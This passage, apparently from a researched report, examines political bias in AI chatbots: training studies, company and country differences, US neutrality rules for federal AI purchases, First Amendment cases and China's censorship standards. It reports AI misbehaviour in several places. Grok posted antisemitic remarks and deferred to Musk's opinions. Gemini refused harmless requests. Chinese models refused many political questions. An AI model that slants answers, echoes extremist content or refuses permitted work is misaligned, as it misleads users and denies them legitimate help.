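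A small imbalance can also grow in training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey answers and varied the share that matched the majority view of Democrats rather than Republicans. On questions covered in training, the models typically became more lopsided than their examples. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers would side with Democrats more than 70% of the time. The preference also spread, more weakly, to questions not covered in training.

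A second round of supervised fine-tuning on evenly split examples removed the preference, but an evenly split round of DPO, a popular way of training on preferences, barely changed it. Smaller models trained on a slanted model's answers also picked up its preference, even when the training data contained no explicit opinion questions.

This suggests how rival companies' chatbots could have come to lean the same way without anyone intending it. A slight imbalance among raters or training examples would be enough to create a lean, and a model trained on the output of another company's model could pick it up.

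### Does rewarding truth move a model left?

Fulay and colleagues also tested whether the lean might come from training models to be truthful. They trained reward models of three sizes on each of four datasets of true and false statements, covering science, everyday facts and similar material. Eleven of the 12 resulting models scored left-wing statements higher than right-wing ones.

The researchers had removed the few political items from the training data. They also checked whether false statements and right-wing statements shared stylistic features, such as more negative words, and found that this might explain the result for one dataset but not for the other three. They couldn't identify the cause.

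This result doesn't prove that the facts favour the left. The truth-trained models favoured the left on labour unions and renewable energy but the right on taxation and the death penalty, and scientific facts cannot settle whether the death penalty is just. Perhaps the models had learned in pretraining to associate factual writing with certain political views. The result is still a problem for critics who present truth-seeking as the cure for a left lean.

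### The country and the company

Models from different places differ politically, as we would expect if companies shape their models' politics. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then had each model rate, in a new conversation, how favourable its own description was. This method avoids asking a model for its opinions.

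Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. American models prompted in English were much more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The Chinese models were more positive about Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Even a single model's answers varied with the language of the prompt. Pretraining text could explain some of these differences, but probably not all. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no clear preference for China in forced choices between countries before post-training, but showed a strong one afterwards.

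Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and centralized authority. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the models' views align "fairly strikingly" with those commonly attributed to their makers. Gemini and Grok fit that pattern well, but the same study found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, which hardly matches those companies' reputations. Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify causes because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models.

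### Did the companies intend it?

AI companies say in their written rules that they intend their chatbots to be neutral, but outsiders can't measure the rules' effect because they can't compare the same model trained with and without them. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Anthropic has trained Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, and that Sacks accused the company of pushing liberal ideology. According to 404 Media, Anthropic replied in part that several studies had found its models not "uniquely politically biased". This is a weak defence, because its models could still be as biased as other companies' models.

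Rules against harmful content may shape a chatbot's politics more than rules about politics do. Hardly anyone objects in principle to a ban on hateful content, but people disagree along party lines about what is hateful, and a company has to choose a definition.

The clearest evidence against a deliberate plan to make chatbots lean left comes from companies that want the opposite. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, offers a chatbot called Truth Search that runs on the AI search engine Perplexity. Brookings found that it cited conservative outlets but still came out left of centre on two political quizzes. Gab's chatbot, Arya, came closer to what its company wanted, landing in the most right-wing category of a Pew quiz. But it gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions, and in the Washington Post's test it still often argued only for the left. If conservative companies can't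 easily get rid of the lean, its presence in other chatbots doesn't prove that anyone wanted it.

### Gemini's founding fathers

Andreessen's favourite example supports his case better. When users asked Gemini's image generator for historical figures in February 2024, it depicted the US founding fathers as men and women of colour in period dress. *How to Prevent Woke AI* calls this the "most notorious example" of the problem. The generator also drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers and 19th-century senators. Within days, Google stopped it from generating images of people, and the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results unacceptable.

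Google explained that it had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than the company intended and refused some harmless requests. The tuning had a reasonable purpose, since a user who asks for a picture of a doctor probably doesn't want a white man every time. Critics replied that Google had put a social goal ahead of accuracy and that its testers should have noticed the problem.

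Both accounts can be true, because Google deliberately pursued diversity, which many conservatives regard as a progressive cause, without intending to rewrite history. Of the incidents here, this one best supports Andreessen's claim, although it involved pictures of people rather than answers about policy.

### Meta's change of course

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that all leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blamed the training text available on the internet. Meta said it wanted Llama to set out both sides of a contentious issue. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated topics, compared with 7% for its predecessor. By Meta's own measure, the new model also gave strongly slanted answers about half as often, at a rate similar to Grok's.

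In August 2025 Meta also settled a lawsuit brought by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist whom its chatbot had falsely linked to the Capitol riot of January 2021. Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political bias in its AI. The appointment may have improved Meta's relations with conservatives, but it doesn't show whether the model improved. Three months later, Llama 4 came last in Anthropic's test of even-handedness, though that test measured something different from Meta's.

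### Grok

Musk has complained since at least 2023 about companies "training A.I. to be woke", and he promised a "maximum truth-seeking" alternative. xAI launched Grok later that year, and the chatbot also replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an employee who had bypassed its review process. The company also started publishing Grok's system prompts, which let outsiders see some of the later changes.

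Musk sometimes intervened personally. According to Brookings, Grok told a user in July 2025 that misinformation and disinformation were the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low fertility rates instead. Brookings thinks fine-tuning probably explains Grok's move to the right, but a change this quick seems more likely to have come from the system prompt. The New York Times compared the May and July versions and found that more than half of the answers to its political questions had shifted to the right.

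According to Maginative, Musk announced on 4 July that Grok had improved "significantly". Within days, Grok's published prompt included new instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if the evidence supported them.

Late on 7 July, xAI also updated the code that fed instructions to Grok's account on X. The next day Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting from users. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening, and Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

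On 12 July xAI apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior" and said the update had been active for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that an outdated instruction had led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, including extremist ones. xAI also blamed lines telling Grok to reply like a human and describing it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI removed the old code and said the fault was unrelated to the underlying model.

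This explanation is plausible but incomplete. None of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so that content must have come from the posts Grok was answering or from its earlier training. The published line about political incorrectness was also active for much of the episode, and outsiders can't tell how much each instruction contributed. Musk wrote that avoiding both extremes was "surprisingly hard", that he had spent hours trying to do it through the system prompt, and that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the underlying model.

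The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called the posts irresponsible and dangerous. A Turkish court restricted access to Grok content that insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland's digital minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission after it abused Polish politicians. The US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million less than a week after the posts.

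xAI had meanwhile released a new model, Grok 4, which had problems of its own. If a user asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. If a user asked what it thought, it sometimes searched for Musk's views in order to match them. On 15 July, Willison (2025) noted, xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis instead of earlier stated beliefs. That didn't end the deference. In November 2025 Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, which Musk put down to manipulative prompts.

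Grok's record shows that a few lines of instruction can change a chatbot's politics overnight, and that the people who write them can't always predict how. It is much less useful for estimating how often ordinary answers are slanted. Users shared the Hitler posts, and the Gemini pictures before them, because they were extreme. A slightly one-sided summary of tax policy would not make the news even if many people read it, and nobody published a count of the unremarkable answers from the same days.

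## Government neutrality rules and the arguments over them

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It applies only to models that federal agencies buy. Trump wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market, but that it must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. His first example of a biased model was evidently Gemini's image generator, though he didn't name it.

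### What the order requires

Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models whose developers followed two Unbiased AI Principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers.

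Trump's broad definition of DEI covers distorting facts about race or sex and manipulating how a model represents them. It also covers the "incorporation" of critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. He did not name any conservative idea as a dogma.

The ban on partisan judgments exempts those that the user prompts or can readily see. A model can write a one-sided speech for an official who asks for one, and a vendor can be open about a model's judgments by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. The ban also covers only what developers do intentionally. If much of the left lean comes from training text and small imbalances in the training examples, a vendor could leave it uncorrected without breaking this rule. An agency that wanted it corrected would have to rely on the order's general demand that models be neutral,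 a term the order doesn't define.

Trump told the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. In other contracts, a vendor that breaches the terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it fails and the agency ends the contract, the vendor pays the cost of taking the model out of service.

### The documents vendors must supply

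OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the principles into a list of documents. This is memorandum M-26-04, of 11 December 2025. Agencies must request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. For some uses, such as a chatbot that serves the public, an agency can ask for more:

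- training steps that affect factual accuracy
- the system prompt, particularly any instructions for questions where the evidence is incomplete or open to interpretation
- the kinds of output that safety filters block
- the methods and results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics
- changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government

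Anthropic's even-handedness test, which uses paired prompts, would fit the fourth item. Vought set no minimum score for models. He also told agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. National security systems are exempt, though he encouraged agencies to apply the guidance to them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

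Vought left out the words "such as DEI" when he quoted the neutrality principle. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* compared the guidance to how the government treats any high-risk contract, although David Sacks had said the order was aimed mainly at DEI.

### Contract terms in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, then spent most of 2026 writing a standard clause. It published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. Companies objected, and GSA published a softer draft in June, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported the final terms.

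| Version | Names DEI as a dogma | Bans encoding partisan judgments | When the vendor owes decommissioning costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, unless the user prompts or can see them | After a chance to fix the breach |
| First GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes | Yes, with no exception | On termination for breach, with no chance to fix it |
| Second GSA draft, June 2026 | No | Yes | After written notice and a chance to fix the breach, up to a cap |
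| Final GSA clause, October 2026 | No | No | On termination for cause, up to 25% of the order |

Under the final clause, a contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make its model prioritize accuracy and objectivity. It must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that commenters found unclear, and may suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem.

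Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the Unbiased AI Principles with "Hallelujah". She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is "both technically and contractually". Although the clause no longer lists the principles, the order still binds agencies, and contractors must still supply related documents and testing methods on request.

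The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add it to its main multiple-vendor contracts on 6 November and to follow with formal rulemaking. No agency appears to have ended a contract for breach of the principles. In early 2026 the government ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces that order to a dispute over the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", not over neutrality.

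None of these rules requires a chatbot sold to the public to be neutral. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill that would require audits of high-risk AI systems for political bias. At the state level, the main dispute is over a Colorado law that requires reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" against protected groups. xAI sued in April 2026, claiming that the law would make developers abandon truth-seeking to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on xAI's side, arguing that the law violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called this the department's first intervention against a state AI law. The law's supporters would call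 it a protection against discrimination, so the federal and Colorado governments disagree about which of them is imposing an ideology.

### The arguments over neutrality mandates

Supporters of the order first cite the government's rights as a buyer. A veterans' agency that uses a chatbot to explain benefits, for example, has good reason to want one that doesn't add political opinions. Critics reply that companies sell much the same model to everyone, so a condition on the government's version could change the public's version too.

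How likely that is depends on where the vendor makes the change. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, a one-sentence instruction reduced the slant that readers perceived, and a vendor could add such an instruction only to the government's system prompt. GSA's first draft would allow this, because it provided for tests of the system as configured for government users. But the order's principles apply to how companies develop their models, and a cautious company may prefer to adjust its model for everyone.

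Another argument for mandates is that a few companies' chatbots answer questions for over a billion people, and experiments have shown that chatbots can shift voters' preferences. Unelected company staff already choose the training examples and instructions, so elected officials could reasonably set a standard for them. This argument supports a rule for all providers better than it supports a rule for government purchasing, which would affect what the public reads only if it spilled over into the chatbots the public uses, as critics fear.

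Critics answer that officials have a direct interest in how chatbots describe them. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants the government to test models for bias but worries that "unsolicited ideological content" could come to mean whatever officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) thinks even "objectivity" leaves an administration some room to push a political agenda, though he considers the final clause much less open to abuse than the drafts. The critics seem right about vague standards. A user who dislikes one company's chatbot can try another, but a rule for all providers could push every chatbot in the same direction.

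Supporters can also argue that disclosure is a light burden, since many developers already publish usage policies and model summaries, and agencies are supposed to avoid asking for sensitive technical data. The burden is heavier for companies that resell or build on another company's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, told GSA that such companies "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which offers customers other companies' models on its platform, asked GSA to withdraw the proposal altogether. Vought had told agencies to consider a vendor's place in the supply chain, and the final clause demands "reasonable efforts", which is more realistic than demanding a guarantee.

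A harder objection is that there is no agreed measure of neutrality, and a model's score depends on the test and on who seems to be asking. Supporters can reply that agencies buy many products using imperfect measures and could at least give every vendor the same test. That would be fairer if vendors knew what the test was, but GSA's March draft reserved the right to keep its tests and data secret. Secrecy makes it harder for vendors to cheat, but also harder for them to dispute a bad result. The June draft required the government to explain its findings to the vendor.

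Critics can also argue that the order isn't neutral, because every dogma it names belongs to the left. A health official studying why more Black women die in childbirth needs a model that can discuss whether discrimination contributes, but a cautious vendor might train its model to avoid the subject. Defenders can reply that DEI was only an example, that the Gemini pictures showed a real problem, and that the truth-seeking principle protects honest answers about race. OMB and GSA have since improved the rules by dropping the reference to DEI, but the definition remains in the order.

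### Four kinds of government action

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech from government interference, gives the government the most freedom to influence speech when it buys something for its own use. It can decide what goes into a leaflet it pays for, and it can presumably decide how its own chatbot answers the public. But in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for speaking on public matters. An agency could reject a chatbot that gives bad answers about benefits, but cancelling a contract because the company's chief executive criticized the president would be much harder to defend.

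Conditions that reach beyond the contract are more doubtful. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a condition that groups receiving money to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, though only for the American groups that had sued. It distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. By analogy, the government could require a neutral system prompt on the chatbot it buys, but a demand that the company also change its public chatbot would look more like the condition the Court rejected. The order falls in between, because it covers only what agencies buy but concerns how companies develop it.

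A neutrality rule for all providers would probably be the hardest to defend in court. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts without a final ruling, but the majority treated the selection and ordering of posts as expression. It also rejected Texas's aim of correcting the balance of views, writing that it is not the government's job "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased". That reasoning seems to apply to chatbots, if their answers count as expression. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether a platform makes a human expressive choice when it leaves an AI model to decide which posts are hateful.

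Officials can also pressure companies without passing a rule. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had pushed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views on guns. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed, holding that officials may criticize and persuade but may not use threats to make private companies suppress speech.

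Two sets of letters from 2025 show how hard it can be to tell persuasion from threats. In March Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He alleged that the Biden administration might have coerced them into building censorship into AI, and asked for their communications with it. Jordan was investigating the kind of conduct that *Vullo* prohibits. His letters also put some pressure on the companies, but Congress has broad power to collect information, and he didn't ask them to change their chatbots' answers.

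In July Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbots' answers when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. He complained that some had put Trump last, called the answers deceptive, and suggested that the companies might have broken Missouri's consumer protection law. Microsoft got a letter even though its chatbot had apparently declined to rank them. The letters are closer to the conduct in *Vullo*, because Bailey had the power to sue and objected to an opinion. A state can punish false claims about a product, but a ranking of presidents, even a poor one, is largely a value judgment.

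### Is a chatbot's output speech?

No court has settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. The best-known ruling came in a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose teenage son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot from Character Technologies. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* by FIRE, a free speech group that criticized her analysis as cursory.

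Conway's decision was narrower than some headlines suggested. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a legal analysis of the case, explains that she let the company rely on its users' First Amendment rights but left open whether a model's output is speech, finding that the company hadn't explained why it would be. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. In July 2026 the Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* still found no definitive guidance from the courts. The issue has since come up in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, where a widow argues that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

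The case against First Amendment protection is that a model has no message of its own. Garcia's lawyers cited an old decision about Blackie, a talking cat. The appeals court in that case saw no need for his owners to assert his right to free speech and added that he could "clearly speak for himself", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

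But the argument for protection doesn't require a chatbot to have rights. Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology industry group, told a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle has no First Amendment rights. On this view, censoring a chatbot violates its users' right to receive information. He added that developers make expressive choices, such as how strongly a model should disagree with its user. EFF and CDT made a similar point in a brief in the Garcia case, using the example of a company that tells raters to reward or penalize answers that match the scientific consensus on climate change.

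Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position on the panel. She said that some of what developers do is expressive but much of it isn't, and that courts will have to separate the two. That seems sensible, and a company's decision about how its chatbot should discuss abortion would be among the easier ones to classify as expressive. Courts may be less protective, though. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose ruled against several large technology companies in a dispute over California's law on algorithmic feeds. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which is hostile to the decision, the ruling protects a platform's choice to block posts but not its choice to recommend them.

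### China's rule

China requires AI services to follow a particular ideology. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They also ban content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image, or undermines national unity.

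Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how to test a model:

| Type of question | Minimum number in the question bank | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| General test questions | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused |
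| Questions the model should answer | 500 | No more than 5% refused |

Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system and history, so a provider can't pass by refusing every political question. It has to train its model to give acceptable answers.

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and Western models. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also refused more often than the Western ones when asked in English, so Chinese-language training text probably isn't the whole explanation. The comparison can't separate the effect of the 2023 rule from that of older censorship laws or companies' own caution, but the rule would be expected to produce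 this pattern.

The American order is very different from China's rules, which prescribe values for every chatbot offered to the public. It tells agencies not to buy models that favour an ideology and leaves other customers free to buy what they like. An American company can publish a chatbot that attacks the president and still sell the government a different version. Critics worry because both systems let officials decide which political content is acceptable. Iorio told the panel that governments' wish to control the viewpoints people see is probably the largest First Amendment danger in AI. A vague neutrality rule could help officials exert that control if they began to treat criticism of themselves as ideological.

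Chatbots may also reflect speech restrictions that don't apply to their users. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, published a study of ten commercial models from companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The board made seven kinds of request in English as a user in Australia, such as asking for critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest. The models were much more likely to criticize the authorities in countries such as the United States, Britain, Japan and Chile than in China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia, where the law restricts such criticism. According to the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude wrote a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against Thailand's king, the Saudi crown prince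 or China's leader.

The board couldn't determine the cause. It suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data, or that companies might have weighed their legal risks. A study published in Nature in May 2026 supports the first possibility. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that the answer depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the chatbots, but they expect governments to start if they haven't already.
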